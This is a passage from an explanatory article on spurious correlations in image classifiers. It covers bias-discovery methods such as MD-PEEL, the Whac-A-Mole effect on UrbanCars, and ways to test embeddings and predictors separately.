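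Alavi's experiments show how much a mistaken decision can reduce accuracy. They used a version of Waterbirds in which the background and a watermark were both correlated with the type of bird. Randomly replacing the backgrounds in training raised worst-group accuracy from 66.5% to 93.4%. But when 5% of the edits also swapped the bird for one of the other class and kept the old label, worst-group accuracy fell to 63.4%. Recolouring an unripe tomato red and keeping the label "unripe" would be the same kind of mistake, and applying a text difference for colour would repeat it for every tomato.

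Background can also be legitimate evidence. Lyou and colleagues acknowledge that their method may fail in rare cases where context is needed to identify an object. Redness was similarly ambiguous in the melanoma experiment.

### Biases that nobody has named

ImageNet is one of the most widely used image datasets, yet its carton watermark went unnoticed until Li and colleagues discovered it. The watermark affects more than cartons. When they added a watermark to every test image, an ordinary ResNet-50's overall accuracy fell from 76.1% to 49.4%, while zero-shot CLIP models lost only about 4 to 5 points.

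A user who had never seen the watermark would not write a sentence about it. A language model asked for likely biases would probably not help either, because nothing about the word "carton" suggests a factory's contact details. Even when a condition is named correctly, text can fail to correct for it if CLIP does not recognise it. This probably happened with LADS on the shift from handwritten digits to photographed house numbers.

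A classifier's mistakes can help reveal its biases. Alavi's method, MD-PEEL, uses a model that can describe images to compare images the classifier gets wrong with images it confidently gets right. A language model then suggests possible biases based on the differences, and the method tests each one by editing images and measuring the change in the classifier's score. MD-PEEL identified the background and watermark biases in the altered version of Waterbirds, both biases in UrbanCars, and the gender bias in CelebA.

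Correcting the biases was harder than naming them. The table below shows worst-group accuracy. The software that built the datasets produced the "exact edits", and an image generator produced the others from text instructions.

| Training | Waterbirds with watermark | Waterbirds | UrbanCars | CelebA |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Ordinary | 66.5% | 74.1% | 20.0% | 44.8% |
| Biases found automatically, exact edits | 98.0% | 93.5% | 94.1% | – |
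| Biases found automatically, generated edits | 78.9% | 80.0% | 72.0% | 42.8% |

With exact edits, the language model only had to choose from a short list that already contained the right corrections, so the results in that row overstate what automatic discovery could achieve on a new dataset. The generated edits often left the bias in place. Only 14% to 43% of those that passed an automatic check changed the background type.

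Better software may reduce these failures, but no method can identify every spurious attribute from training data alone. Alavi notes that two accounts of how the data arose can fit the same images and labels equally well but imply that different features will remain reliable. Choosing between them requires additional information, such as a description of the task or images from another setting.

### Correcting one bias can expose another

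Li and colleagues built UrbanCars to test what happens when a dataset contains two biases and a method corrects only one. They used group DRO with labels for the background, the added object or both. The table shows how far accuracy fell below its level on data with the same biases as the training set.

| Labels used in the correction | Background unusual | Object unusual | Both unusual |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
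| None (ordinary training) | 15.3 points | 11.2 points | 69.2 points |
| Background only | 4.2 points | 26.9 points | 56.5 points |
| Object only | 31.4 points | 0.5 points | 54.9 points |
| Background and object | 10.9 points | 3.6 points | 16.4 points |

Correcting for either cue more than doubled the loss when only the other was unusual. Three other methods that used labels for one cue also increased the loss when only the other was unusual. Li and colleagues call this a Whac-A-Mole dilemma, after the game in which hitting one mole makes another appear.

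Alavi's analysis explains how this can happen without the model giving more weight to the remaining cue. In a simple linear model, each cue adds to the correct class's score if it agrees with the label and subtracts from it otherwise. Suppose the car contributes 2, the background 2.5 and the object 1. The prediction is correct if the total is positive.

| Test image | Both cues in use | Object ignored |
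|---|---:|---:|
| Only the background is unusual | 2 − 2.5 + 1 = 0.5 | 2 − 2.5 = −0.5 |
| Both are unusual | 2 − 2.5 − 1 = −1.5 | 2 − 2.5 = −0.5 |

In the first image, the object had offset the misleading background, so the classifier gets the image wrong once it no longer uses the object, even though the background's weight hasn't changed. It still gets the second image wrong, but by a smaller margin. Alavi proves that in this model, correcting more biases never lowers the worst accuracy across all combinations, although it can lower the accuracy of particular groups.

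The watermarked photographs followed this pattern. Randomising the watermark lowered accuracy on birds with only an unusual background from 91.9% to 86.2%, but raised worst-group accuracy from 66.5% to 85.8%. Correcting both biases raised worst-group accuracy to 98.2%. A CLIP ViT-B/16 also changed in the predicted directions, both with fine-tuning and a linear probe. Removing wall colour from a room classifier could therefore cause new errors if colour had been compensating for misleading furniture.

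Sarridis and colleagues found almost no relationship between model size and worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars, so a larger model is not a dependable remedy. Li and colleagues had more success by training a separate final layer for each type of bias and combining the layers' outputs according to the image. This reduced the three accuracy losses seen with ordinary training to 2.1, 2.7 and 5.9 points, but it requires knowing the types of bias in advance.

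### Testing the embedding and the predictor separately

Claims that a representation is invariant, that a predictor is invariant, and that accuracy is high each require a different test. The tests for wall colour could be as follows.

| Claim | Test | Evidence against the claim |
|---|---|---|
| The embedding does not reveal wall colour within a class | Train flexible classifiers to predict colour, separately for bedrooms and kitchens | They beat guessing on new images |
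| The room classifier ignores wall colour | Repaint the walls in individual images and leave everything else alone | Its score changes more than it does after irrelevant edits |
| Accuracy holds when wall colour changes | Test every combination of room, colour and other suspected cues | Accuracy is lower for some combinations |

If wall colour can be predicted from the embedding but the current classifier does not use it, a new classifier trained on the same embedding could still learn to use it. Training one on deliberately biased data would show whether it does. A probe's failure to detect an attribute is weaker evidence than a success, because a different probe may still detect it, as happened after linear erasure.

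Retraining only the final layer tests whether the embedding contains enough information about the intended property. When Alavi did this with edited images of the watermarked birds, worst-group accuracy rose from 66.5% to 95.7%. The encoder already represented the birds well, so the problem was mainly in the classifier. On the cats and dogs, the same procedure reached only 19.0%, while retraining the whole network reached 71.3%. Alavi had trained that encoder from scratch on the biased images, and it had never learned to represent the animals adequately.

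Tests of the predictor should measure changes in the score as well as the answer. Alavi trained networks on images with eight cues that all pointed to the same class. Changing one cue rarely changed the answer because the other seven outweighed it. As a result, a test based on changed answers found no bias in three of five runs, while a test based on scores found all eight cues.

The test's results also depend on the choice of control edits. When Alavi compared suspected biases with minor changes such as flipping or cropping an image, the test wrongly confirmed 10 of 30 harmless edits as biases. It confirmed none when the controls were edits of the same kind, such as replacing one water background with another.

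*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey, notes that the usual evaluations mainly check whether a model avoids known shortcuts, not whether it uses meaningful features. Statistical guarantees have the same limitation. Alavi's bound on a classifier's error on edited images covers only the kinds of edit tested, applied one at a time. It adds the classifier's error on ordinary images to the rate at which edits change its answer, with allowances for sampling error and faulty edits. For the watermarked birds, the bound was 7.8% to 8.9%, while the measured error was 1.6% to 1.8%.
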